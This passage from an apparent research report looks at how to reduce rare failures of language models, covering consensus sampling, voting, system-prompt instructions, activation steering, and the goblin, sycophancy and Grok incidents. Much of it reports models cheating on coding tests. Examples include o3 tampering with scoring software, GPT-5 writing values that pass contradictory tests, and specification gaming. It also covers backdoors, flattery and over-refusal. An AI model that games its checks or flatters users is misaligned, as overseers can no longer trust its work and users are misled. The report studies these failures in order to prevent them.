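This conflicts with the need for overlap, because similar models are more likely to produce the same replies but also tend to make the same mistakes. Sun and colleagues' classifiers had more trouble telling apart different sizes of one model, Qwen2.5, and were right only 63–86% of the time, so those models may overlap far more than rival chatbots do. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, were especially likely to give the same wrong answer. Models that were individually more accurate were also especially likely to do this,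 which suggests that the problem could grow as models improve.

The method is also a poor defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training, because the same jailbreak often works on many models. Kalai guessed that jailbreaks might succeed about 5% of the time on today's models, and a guarantee of at most ten times that rate, or 50%, is of little use. The method is better suited to backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone plants in a model during training, because an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than $k-s$ of the models. An uncompromised model should also be extremely unlikely to write a planted flaw or a coded message by accident, so multiplying that risk by ten or even a thousand might still leave it tiny.

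All of this requires the probability that each model gives to the whole reply, which many commercial services don't provide. The proof also assumes that the reported probabilities are correct, so the guarantee wouldn't hold if a compromised model could misreport its own. Asking each model to score the reply instead would avoid the need for probabilities, but it would turn the models back into checkers, which can't recognise these failures.

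### A version that never abstains

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026) consider frequent abstention too great a drawback for everyday use. Their variant, Reliable Consensus Sampling, appeared in December 2025 as a preprint, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*. It runs the same $R$ rounds, but if it rejects every candidate, it keeps up to $s$ of those that came closest to acceptance. It then releases whichever of these has the highest combined probability under the $n-s$ models that assign it the highest probabilities, where $n$ is the number of models.

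That last step can undo the protection, since a reply that only one model would write can win. The limit on the risk becomes

$$R \times (\text{average risk of the safe models}) + (1-Z)^R \rho$$

where $\rho$ is the chance that the fallback releases an unsafe reply. Cui and colleagues argue that the second term becomes negligible as the number of rounds grows. This is true if the models overlap substantially. If they barely overlap, nearly every request reaches the fallback, and the limit is little better than $\rho$.

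In the three-model example, the original method never releases U, even if the third model writes nothing else. The variant releases U only if all three rounds draw it, which happens 0.24% of the time. If the third model wrote only U, that would rise to about 11%, because its probability of 1 for U is higher than any probability the others give to A or B.

Cui and colleagues report that their variant raised the "safe rate" from 12.6% to 77.4% on average. They count a reply as safe if a safe model wrote it, and they don't count abstentions as safe. Most of the gain therefore comes from answering requests on which the original abstained. When safe models were in the majority and the unsafe ones did not collude, the original abstained on 71.8% of requests and released an unsafe model's reply on 7.8%. The variant never abstained, but it released an unsafe model's reply on 17.1%.

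The comparison looks better for the variant if one counts only released replies, since about 17% of the variant's came from unsafe models, compared with about 28% of the original's. But neither figure measures harm, because an unsafe model can write a harmless reply that the safe models would also have written, and consensus sampling is designed to let those through. The researchers also simulated the unsafe models by altering the probabilities of safe ones. When the user would never learn that a reply was bad, abstaining seems the better choice.

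### Why majority voting is different

A simpler way to use agreement is to collect many answers and release the most common one. The vote is over the answers themselves, whereas a panel of checkers votes on whether to approve a draft. This works when the right answer is more common than any other single answer, even if most of the answers are wrong.

Voting makes things worse when a bad answer is the most common one. Model 3 in the example writes the bad reply U 40% of the time, and the good replies A and B 30% of the time each. U would almost always win a vote among a thousand draws, because the good replies split their votes.

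In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested voting with 13 fairly small open models that had to answer before explaining their reasoning. On a set of school maths problems, a single answer was right 34.3% of the time. When the same model gave 30 answers to each problem, at least one was right for 54.4% of the problems. Voting still brought almost no improvement, and accuracy with five votes was 34.1%. Voting has done much better on the same test when the wrong answers differed from each other. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an experiment in which voting raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points.

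Using different models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of multiple-choice questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

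## How far does a system-prompt instruction reduce a rare failure, and why does it sometimes fail?

An instruction in the system prompt needs no checker, and it changes the probabilities of all possible replies at once, good ones included.

Suppose a model has two possible continuations at some step, and the instruction lowers the bad one's score by $\delta$ relative to the good one's. If the bad one's chance was $p$ without the instruction, then at temperature 1 its new chance $p'$ satisfies

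$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{-\delta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The instruction divides the odds of the bad continuation by $e^{\delta}$. If $\delta$ is 2.3, the odds fall tenfold, so a 1% chance drops to about 0.1% and a 99% chance to about 91%. If $\delta$ is 6.9, the odds fall a thousandfold, and the 99% chance drops to about 9%. A strong enough instruction can therefore help even on prompts where the model would otherwise fail nearly every time.

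The size of $\delta$ varies between prompts, and on some it may be close to zero. Suppose an instruction has no effect on a share $u$ of the failures and cuts the others to a fraction $k$ of their former rate. A failure rate of $b$ then becomes

$$b\,[\,u + (1-u)\,k\,]$$

If an instruction has no effect on 10% of the failures and cuts the rest a thousandfold, the overall rate falls only about tenfold. More forceful wording would barely lower the rate further unless it also prevented some of that 10%.

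Training can increase $\delta$. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,850 real system prompts from two public libraries of custom chatbots. They used these to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, first on examples of assistants following their prompts and then on pairs of good and bad replies. The trained model followed system prompts better than GPT-4o-mini on all the study's benchmarks, even though OpenAI had trained GPT-4o-mini to rank instructions. It also beat DeepSeek R1, whose template puts the system prompt before the conversation with no marker between them.

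The position of an instruction also matters. Mu and colleagues found that models that could follow a constraint in the user's message did not always follow the same constraint in the system prompt.

### Tests with and without an instruction

For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built coding tasks that a model can complete only by cheating. They altered the tests in existing programming problems to contradict the written descriptions. In one puzzle, the correct program returns 2 for one input, but the altered test requires 3. The model is instructed to give the description priority over the tests, so a model whose program passes every test has disobeyed its instructions. This makes cheating easy to count without a judge.

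On 103 short puzzles, the researchers compared four instructions, all of which forbade changing the tests. The loosest also asked the model to pass all the tests, and another left out that request. A stricter one asked the model to point out flawed tests, and added that a correct program mattered more than passing them. The strictest told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, and not to shape its code to pass. With either of the two loosest versions, the OpenAI models GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85% of the puzzles. With the strictest, GPT-5 cheated on 1% and o3 on 33%. (One per cent of 103 puzzles is a single puzzle, so GPT-5's true rate could be as high as about 5%.)

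They also tried strict and loose wording on 349 larger tasks from real software projects, where the difference was much smaller. An added option to stop had a larger effect on the OpenAI models:

| Tasks | Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short puzzles | Strictest wording | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Short puzzles | Strictest wording | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Large tasks | Strict wording | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
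| Large tasks | Strict wording | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Large tasks | Option to stop | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Large tasks | Option to stop | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The fall of five percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 could be chance, but the 12-point fall for GPT-5 is too large for that.

The option to stop let the model end the run by submitting a fixed phrase that asked for human intervention. The prompt instructed the model to do this if it found an error in the task. The strict wording already included an instruction to stop, but without this option the software reported the failed tests and required another turn. That contradiction may partly explain why GPT-5 kept cheating. The option reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1, so this explanation doesn't cover every model.

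Prompt instructions helped less in tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems on software and research tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 often raised its score by tampering with the scoring software instead of doing the task. METR added four texts to the prompt of a task on optimising the training of a language model, and ran the task 20 times with each. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat or not to "reward hack" had almost no effect, and most runs still began with a plan to cheat. When the added text presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 runs.

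With twenty runs per prompt, METR was likely to detect only a large effect. By the sample-size formula given earlier, it had about an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 40%, so it could easily have missed a smaller improvement.

A one-week project from a December 2025 training course, published by BlueDot, got a different result with other wording. On METR's training-optimisation task, o3 cheated in all ten runs, and clearer rules about what it could not do made no difference. After the line "Any attempt on cheating will result in disqualification" was added, it cheated in three of ten. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, but with only ten runs, the true cheating rate with the added line could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The author called the effect brittle and could not say what general principle it illustrated.

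A language model judged those ten runs, and it may have missed some of the cheating. Zhong and colleagues tested how well two Claude models could detect cheating in transcripts known to contain it. The models found 86–89% of the cases on the short puzzles, but only 42–65% on the large tasks. An instruction could therefore lower the measured rate of cheating just by making the cheating harder to detect.

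Instructions also helped outside coding. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings, five of which involved no programming. In one, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a customer-service assistant could protect its rating by not sending the rating link to angry customers. Telling models not to exploit a particular weakness in the setup, or allowing them to give up, substantially reduced the unwanted behaviour but did not eliminate it.

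Most of the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current ones, and whether they have risen or fallen is hard to guess. Zhong and colleagues found that newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7, but GPT-5, the best performer in their tests, had one of the highest cheating rates on the large tasks. Guo and colleagues describe how OpenAI has since trained models specifically on conflicting instructions. This training may have made its newer models more obedient.

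### From frequent failures to rare ones

All of these experiments used tasks on which the models failed often, mainly because studying rare failures takes so many runs. METR found that o3 cheated in only 0.7% of runs on HCAST, another of its task sets. Showing that an instruction halves that rate would take about 6,700 runs with the instruction and 6,700 without, compared with METR's 20 runs per wording.

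A result for a frequent failure can be applied to a rare one in at least two ways, depending on whether the rare failures are clustered or spread. If they come from a few prompts that fail as often as the test tasks, the instruction should divide the overall rate by the same number as in the test. If every prompt has the same small chance of failing, it makes more sense to assume that the instruction divides the odds by the same number. For a failure that occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies, the two assumptions give these new rates per 100,000:

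| Result in the test | If failures are clustered | If failures are spread |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, short puzzles, 92% to 1% | 0.11 | 0.009 |
| o3, short puzzles, 85% to 33% | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5, large tasks, strict wording, 66% to 54% | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5, large tasks, option to stop, 54% to 9% | 1.7 | 0.8 |

The spread column has lower rates because the same change in the odds of failure reduces the rate of a frequent failure by a smaller factor. When the rate starts at 85%, an instruction that makes the odds 11 times smaller reduces the rate by a factor of only 2.6. The same reduction in odds would reduce the rate of a rare failure almost 11-fold.

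METR's results suggest that o3's cheating was heavily concentrated in certain tasks. On one task in RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, o3 eventually cheated in every run. Cheating was more than 43 times as common across RE-Bench as across HCAST, another task set, which METR suggests may be because the model could read the entire scoring program in RE-Bench. When failures are this concentrated, it is reasonable to test an instruction on the prompts that often produce them, since those prompts account for most of the overall failure rate.

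Both columns are probably optimistic, because they depend on an instruction working as well on the rare failure as it did in the test. Zhong and colleagues revised their wording repeatedly to minimise one known kind of cheating. In a product, the remaining failures may be rare because they occur in unusual situations, and an instruction written for the typical case may miss them.

There is a little direct evidence about an instruction against a less common failure. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) gave Tulu3-8B, a small open model, the openings of passages from its training data and counted a failure when its continuation closely matched the original. A system prompt that told the model not to reproduce such text lowered the failure rate from 19.9% to 16.0% for web pages, a reduction of about a fifth, and from 1.2% to 1.0% for books, a reduction of about a sixth. The drop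 for books is probably a single passage, because the book scores always move in steps of 0.2 percentage points, which suggests a test set of about 500 passages.

### Too many instructions

A system prompt often contains many rules, and the model has to follow a new instruction along with all the others. Mu and colleagues found an average of 5.1 rules per prompt in their collection, counting only rules that a reply could clearly pass or fail. They then took the prompt of a text adventure game and added between 1 and 20 rules about what to write under particular conditions. The rules did not conflict, and nobody tried to trick the model. All five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, did reasonably well with a few rules, but their pass rates approached zero as the number of rules grew.

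Part of this decline may be arithmetic. If a test requires the model to follow every rule, and the model follows each one 90% of the time independently, it will pass 59% of tests with five rules and only 12% with 20. A pass rate of 1% with 20 rules would mean the model followed each rule about 79% of the time. The chance that the model follows any one instruction may therefore fall much less than the pass rate.

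A developer who adds an instruction to a long prompt should check whether the model still follows the older instructions. The new instruction could stop one failure but cause another, and a test for only the first would not detect the second.

The reasoning model o3-mini, which works through a problem before answering, did better than GPT-4o on this test. Mu and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model find the relevant rule in a long text. Reasoning helped less in tests where the user's message conflicted with the system prompt. Listing more rules may therefore become less of a problem as models improve, while contradictory rules remain one. If one line asks for a complete answer every time and another tells the model to stop when information is missing, combining them into one consistent rule is safer than relying on the model to choose correctly.

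### Long conversations

An instruction that works at the start of a conversation may work less well later. Mu and colleagues gave models system prompts that told them to stick to a certain job, then added 5, 10 or 20 examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, to the conversation. The examples appeared as earlier exchanges between the user and the model in half of the 504 tests, and in a single user message in the rest.

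The researchers' trained version of Llama 3.1 8B was more likely to abandon its job the more examples it was given as earlier exchanges. Adding more examples did not have this effect when they were all in one message, so the amount of text between the instruction and the reply can't be the whole explanation.

A more likely reason is that the earlier exchanges showed the model apparently ignoring its instruction. A language model tends to continue the pattern of the text before it, so each off-task reply makes another more likely. The researchers also tried a technique that makes the model pay more attention to the system prompt while it writes, but no version they tested helped much. This is further evidence against the idea that instructions fade with distance, though the technique may have been too crude to help.

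If one failure makes the next more likely, the failure rate at the start of conversations can underestimate the overall rate. Suppose a model fails on 0.01% of replies until its first failure and on 5% after that. In a conversation with 50 replies, the chance of at least one failure is about 0.5%. But a conversation that has one failure will have, on average, about 1.2 more, so the total number of failures is more than double what it would be if the rate stayed at 0.01%. To detect this effect, a developer has to test the instruction on whole conversations, including some in which the model has already failed.

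*Lost in Delusion* (2026) lengthened conversations more naturally than filler tasks do. Its researchers generated 4,200 conversations with six models, in matched versions where the user showed distress either with or without delusional beliefs. The models detected distress equally well in both versions but differed in whether they acted on it. The researchers hypothesize that the cause is "narrative debt". The term suggests that a model has more trouble breaking with a user's story after going along with it.

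### Naming the thing to avoid

An instruction that forbids something has to describe it, which puts the forbidden words in the model's prompt. Models often reuse words from their prompts, so an instruction not to mention goblins could in principle make goblins more likely. Similarly, people who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one, an effect psychologists call ironic rebound.

When an instruction bans a word, the model's obedience lowers the word's score by $\delta_{\text{ban}}$, but seeing the word in the instruction raises it by $\delta_{\text{name}}$. The instruction works if $\delta_{\text{ban}}$ is larger, which depends on the model. A model with little training in following system prompts could have a small $\delta_{\text{ban}}$, so a ban is more likely to backfire on it.

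There is little evidence on whether naming banned words in a prompt affects how often a model uses them. Mu and colleagues added lists of banned words to some of their system prompts and found that both the original and the trained Llama 3.1 8B did worse on those tests. But the models had to avoid the words as well as follow the rest of the prompt, which is harder even if naming the words has no effect. Measuring that effect would have required counting how often the same words appeared without the ban.

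METR found that telling o3 not to cheat hardly changed how often it planned to. This is only weak evidence against a strong rebound, because o3 already cheated in most runs, which left little room for an increase. METR also suggests that seeing the scoring program may have put the idea of exploiting it into the model's context. That would resemble the effect of naming a forbidden thing, although the program also gave the model a practical opportunity to cheat.

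A developer can check for a rebound by comparing three versions of the prompt: one with no instruction, one that names the unwanted thing, and one that describes only what the model should do. For example, the third version might say "Use examples from everyday life" instead of "do not mention goblins". If the model mentions goblins more often when the prompt names them than when it has no instruction, naming them has caused a rebound.

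### Failures the instruction does not seem to cover

An instruction can also fail because the situation doesn't resemble the one it describes. In an example from Mu and colleagues, the system prompt tells an assistant to write sales emails to potential customers and avoid other topics. A user who can't cancel a television subscription asks for a "cold email" to the head of Apple. Llama 3.1 8B writes the email because the request looks like the assistant's usual work, while GPT-4o explains that it only helps with sales emails.

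In Chen and colleagues' experiment with copied text, an instruction against copying had little effect when the model was continuing an excerpt, a task that doesn't mention copying. It had a much larger effect when a user openly asked for a famous passage, such as the first 100 words of a particular book. The model's success rate on such requests, which the researchers counted as a useful ability, fell from 28.0% to 17.3%.

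So the instruction removed more than a third of the quotations that users had asked for, but only about a fifth of the unwanted copying from web pages. The likely reason is that a request for a quotation is obviously about reproducing text, so the model connects it with the instruction. (By the ranking of instructions, a model that refuses such a request is arguably obeying correctly. The fault then lies with an instruction that forbids more than the developer wanted.)

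Training improved the model's response to the instruction. Chen and colleagues trained Tulu3-8B on pairs of passages, each with an original text and a paraphrase. When the system prompt said "Copying: No", the training favoured the paraphrase, and when it said "Copying: Yes", the original. They also mixed in ordinary training examples to preserve the model's other abilities:

| Version | Copied web text | Copied book text | Requested quotations |
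|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no instruction | 19.9% | 1.2% | 28.0% |
| Original, told not to copy | 16.0% | 1.0% | 17.3% |
| Trained, "Copying: No" | 7.6% | 0.6% | 10.5% |
| Trained, "Copying: Yes" | 16.1% | 0.4% | 27.5% |

After this training, a two-word instruction cut web copying by more than half compared with the opposite setting. The original model could evidently paraphrase, but had not learned to do so when a system prompt asked it to. When told not to copy, the trained model still failed to produce most of the requested quotations. A developer would therefore have to know in advance which conversations call for quotations and switch the setting accordingly.

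An instruction that describes the forbidden behaviour too narrowly can also replace one failure with another. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, every prompt forbade changing the tests. When Claude models cheated on the large tasks with conflicting tests, they changed the tests anyway in more than 79% of cases. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, some of which left the tests untouched. In one case, GPT-5 wrote a type of value that counted as equal to any piece of text, so two contradictory tests both passed.

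A developer who counted only altered tests would have scored that reply as a success for the instruction. It is better to describe a rule's purpose as well as the prohibited action, and to count any reply that defeats that purpose as a failure. The strictest wording described the purpose by telling the model not to shape its code to pass the tests. It worked well on the short puzzles but much less well on the large tasks.

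### When the model recognises the failure and does it anyway

Sometimes better wording doesn't help because the model can already identify the behaviour as unwanted. After o3 produced a plan to cheat on one of METR's tasks, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks o3 reliably answered "yes", so its cheating there may have involved a misunderstanding.

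Training that rewards high scores is a likely cause of such behaviour. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four open models with versions of the same models trained with reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. This training increased how often the models exploited flaws in a task by 32% to 170%. Averaged over the models, the rate roughly quadrupled in coding tasks and rose by 43% in the others. Many of the training tasks involved coding, where a program that passes the tests earns the reward even if it doesn't do what the tests were meant to check.

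An instruction not to cheat may then lower the score of the cheating reply by the same $\delta$ as in the earlier formula, but training has made that reply more likely to begin with. If training has raised the chance of cheating from 1% to 50%, an instruction that divides the odds by 10 reduces it to 9%. Before the training, the same instruction would have reduced it to 0.1%.

Giving the model more time to think doesn't seem to solve this. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared low and high reasoning settings for six models, and all six exploited flaws more often at the high setting, although for three the difference could have been chance. Reasoning training helps a model find a rule in a long prompt, but it may also make the model more likely to break a rule that prevents it from getting a high score.

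It may help to tell the model what to do once it has recognised the problem. *Lost in Delusion* tested prompts that had the model assess the conversation, and those that included explicit guidance on delusions lowered both of the study's main measures of harmful replies. This fits the finding that the models detected distress but did not always act on it. Similarly, the option to stop in ImpossibleBench gave the model a specific action to take when it found a flawed test.

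### Effects on replies that were already fine

When a failure is rare, nearly all the replies that an instruction affects would have been fine without it. Suppose a failure occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, and an instruction prevents nine of the ten but also makes the model refuse one in every 1,000 harmless requests. The instruction then causes about 100 needless refusals, which researchers call over-refusal. These are like a checker's false alarms, except that the developer gets no list of rejected replies to inspect.

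The measured side effects vary widely. Chen and colleagues' instruction against copying removed more than a third of the requested quotations. The four instructions in ImpossibleBench made no statistically significant difference to how many of the original, solvable short puzzles the models solved. The option to stop lowered performance on the original large tasks only slightly.

The difference probably depends on how similar the wanted behaviour is to the unwanted one. Quoting on request and copying by accident both reproduce memorised text, so an instruction against one easily affects the other. Honest programming and cheating on tests have less in common, and the strictest instruction in ImpossibleBench applied only when the model found a flawed test.

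An instruction can also have side effects other than refusals. A model told to avoid unsafe medical advice might still answer every question but add a warning to each answer, which a count of refusals would miss. Two comparisons cover most side effects. One uses harmless requests that resemble the forbidden kind, such as questions about goblins in folklore, where side effects should be most frequent. The other uses a random sample of ordinary conversations to estimate how much users would notice. A developer who made only the first comparison would probably overestimate the side effects in ordinary use.

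Sometimes a developer can remove the opportunity for a failure instead of forbidding it. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models then solved fewer of the original tasks because they could no longer use the tests as a guide. Letting the models read but not edit the tests restored their performance on those tasks. Read-only access didn't stop other methods of cheating, so it helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests.

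### Steering the model's activations instead

Developers with access to a model's internals can use steering instead of adding text to the prompt. Steering directly changes activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. Angell and colleagues used this kind of edit to make models fail more often, but it can also be used to suppress unwanted content.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, developed a version called Reference-free Preference Steering. For each concept, such as "terms related to apple trees", they collected pairs of replies to the same request, one that contained the concept and one that did not. From about 72 pairs, they trained a direction $w$ in the space of activations that corresponds to the concept. The model's own parameters stay the same. To suppress the concept, the software replaces each activation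 $h$ at a chosen layer of the model with

$$h - \frac{\max(0,\; h \cdot w)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

The product $h \cdot w$ measures how far the activation points in the direction of the concept. If the product is positive, the formula removes the part of the activation in that direction; otherwise it leaves the activation unchanged.

Wu and colleagues tested their steering method on Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Earlier research had found prompting more effective than steering, and the new method narrowed the gap substantially without closing it. When attackers tried to get round the suppression, their prompts often defeated a written instruction, but the steered models remained resistant. An attacker can write text that contradicts an instruction, but steering edits the model's activations regardless of the text.

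That advantage matters less for failures that ordinary users trigger by accident, and an instruction is much easier to write and change. Steering also needs access to the model's internals. The concepts in these tests were mostly topics or simple features of a text, such as a telephone number. It is harder to say whether a single direction could suppress something like inventing a search result, since the words in an invented result may look just like those in a real one.

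Another method, known as classifier-free guidance, strengthens an existing instruction. At each step, the software computes the token scores twice, once with the system prompt ($z_1$) and once without it ($z_0$), and then uses

$$z = z_0 + \gamma\,(z_1 - z_0)$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives the ordinary model. Setting it to 2 doubles the instruction's effect on the scores, so an instruction that divided the odds of a bad token by 10 now divides them by 100. Mu and colleagues also excluded tokens to which the ordinary model gave a low probability, because exaggerating the scores can otherwise make strange words more likely.

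This method improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on every benchmark tested, but did little for a version already trained to follow system prompts. It roughly doubles the computation for each reply and amplifies an instruction's side effects along with its benefits. It also cannot fix failures that the instruction misses, because if the system prompt leaves the scores unchanged on some prompt, $z_1 - z_0$ is zero, and multiplying it by any $\gamma$ has no effect.

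## What happened when developers patched released models with an instruction?

Companies sometimes add an instruction to a released product to stop an unwanted behaviour, but they rarely publish the results. OpenAI and xAI publicly explained a few such cases after the behaviour had become embarrassing. Neither gave failure rates with and without the instruction, so these cases are better evidence of how developers use such patches than of how well the patches work.

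### The goblins in Codex

OpenAI first looked into its models' use of the word "goblin" in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar in conversation. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included in a check on verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so the 175% rise could have been from 1 mention per 100,000 replies to 2.75, or from 100 to 275.

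The numbers did not seem alarming at the time, and OpenAI found the cause only after GPT-5.4 had made the habit more obvious. Many of the mentions were in replies to users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which had a system prompt that asked for playful language. These replies made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so they averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other replies.

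The prompt was only part of the explanation. OpenAI compared replies from the model's reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with replies to the same task that did not. One reward, designed to encourage the Nerdy style, tended to score the replies with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined.

That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the habit spread beyond it. Mentions were much rarer without the prompt, but during training they rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. OpenAI thinks a feedback loop made this worse. The reward favoured playful replies, some of which mentioned goblins, and some of the model's replies then became examples for later training. The examples used to train GPT-5.5 included many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further investigation revealed related tics involving raccoons, trolls,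 ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI's staff noticed this as soon as they tested the model in the coding tool Codex, so they added an instruction to the developer prompt.

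This ban on mentioning irrelevant creatures appears twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*. Its effect is not publicly known. OpenAI's report of 29 April 2026 does not say how often Codex mentioned creatures before or after the change.

Users can remove the instruction with a command OpenAI published, which deletes every line containing "goblins" from a copy of Codex's instructions and starts the program with the rest. Anyone could therefore run the same coding requests with and without the ban and count the replies that mention goblins. If the instruction reduced the share of such replies from 1% to 0.1%, about 1,100 replies with it and 1,100 without it would usually be enough to detect the difference, by the sample-size formula given earlier.

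It does no harm if users remove an instruction that only prevents silly metaphors, but an instruction against something dangerous would need to be kept where users cannot edit it.

### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

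A user extracted the old and new prompts from ChatGPT, and Willison (2025) compared them. The old one told the model to match the user's "vibe". The new one told it to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee at first blamed the old wording. The company later said that the "vibe" phrase was not the cause, and that the new prompt was a temporary measure while it replaced the model.

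In an early assessment, OpenAI attributed the flattery to training. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. Together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

OpenAI says it changed the prompt to reduce much of the harm quickly, but it published no measurement of how well this worked. It may have lacked a good baseline, because its tests before release did not include one for flattery. OpenAI also began restoring the old model within about a day of changing the prompt, so a later fall in complaints would be weak evidence that the new prompt helped.

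OpenAI's decision to replace the model suggests that it did not consider the instruction sufficient, although it may have planned to do both from the start. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so even a partial fix could have been worthwhile for a day or two.

Going back to an earlier model works only if that model doesn't have the problem. OpenAI had an earlier version of GPT-4o available that flattered users less. For the goblin problem, going back from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.4 would have meant giving up a newer model for one with a milder form of the same habit.

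### Grok

xAI's chatbot Grok answers posts on the social network X. In 2025, changes to its system prompt contributed to two serious failures.

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts, including a question about a picture of a dog and another about a baseball player's performance. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation early that morning. According to its statement, which IT-Online quotes, the change had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". The company restored the earlier prompt and promised to publish its prompts, require a review of every change, and have staff watch for bad replies around the clock.

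The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that by 21 May Grok was answering questions on the subject from mainstream academic sources. This comes from a journalist's check of some replies, so it doesn't give a failure rate. But the timing, the odd subject and xAI's own account make it very likely that a single prompt change put a political claim into replies about dogs.

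The causes of the July failure are less clear, because the instructions changed more than once within a few days. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Another new instruction told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Late on 7 July, a software update accidentally restored some outdated instructions. The next day Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI took the chatbot offline.

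xAI looked for the cause with ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see whether the behaviour changes. Its statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), blames three of the outdated instructions. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. The others told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human.

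Although the last two instructions sound harmless, according to xAI they made Grok go along with earlier posts in a thread, even hateful ones. If so, the failures would have clustered in threads that already contained hate speech, and regenerating a reply there would probably have produced another hateful one.

The ablations are the closest either company came to publishing a controlled test of an instruction, but xAI did not say how many replies it examined or how many were bad with each version. Willison points out that the line about political correctness that xAI blamed does not appear in the history of its published prompts, so outsiders could not easily repeat the work.

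It is also unclear which part of the repair worked. xAI removed the outdated instructions and reorganised the software around them. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reports that xAI had already said on 8 July that it had taken action to block hate speech before Grok posted it. Blocking posts in this way requires a checker, so any later improvement could have come from the checker, the new prompt or both.

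In a 12 July post reproduced by Maginative (2025), Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok with instructions, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". xAI had blamed the prompt. Musk and xAI could both be right if training had made hateful replies possible and the instructions then made them much more likely. In that case, removing the instructions would restore the earlier failure rate, but reducing it further would require a different fix.

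A few days later xAI patched its new model, Grok 4, in the same way. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme, and when they asked for its opinion, it searched for Musk's. On 15 July, xAI announced changes to the prompts, which Willison (2025) reproduced. One new instruction required replies to come from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. Another was to avoid web searches when the question was about the model itself. xAI later added the words "even when asked" to this instruction, which suggests that the first version did not cover every case. xAI published the new wording but no test results.

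### Training against replies that rarely appear

Retraining could in principle have removed the goblins from GPT-5.5 itself, so that users couldn't bring them back by deleting the instruction. But ordinary reinforcement learning is poorly suited to rare failures. It trains the model on its own replies, so it can directly correct a bad reply only if the model happens to write it. If one reply in a million is bad in this way, a training run with 100,000 replies has only about a 10% chance of including even one. As the model improves, its remaining mistakes appear less often in training, so fewer of them are directly corrected.

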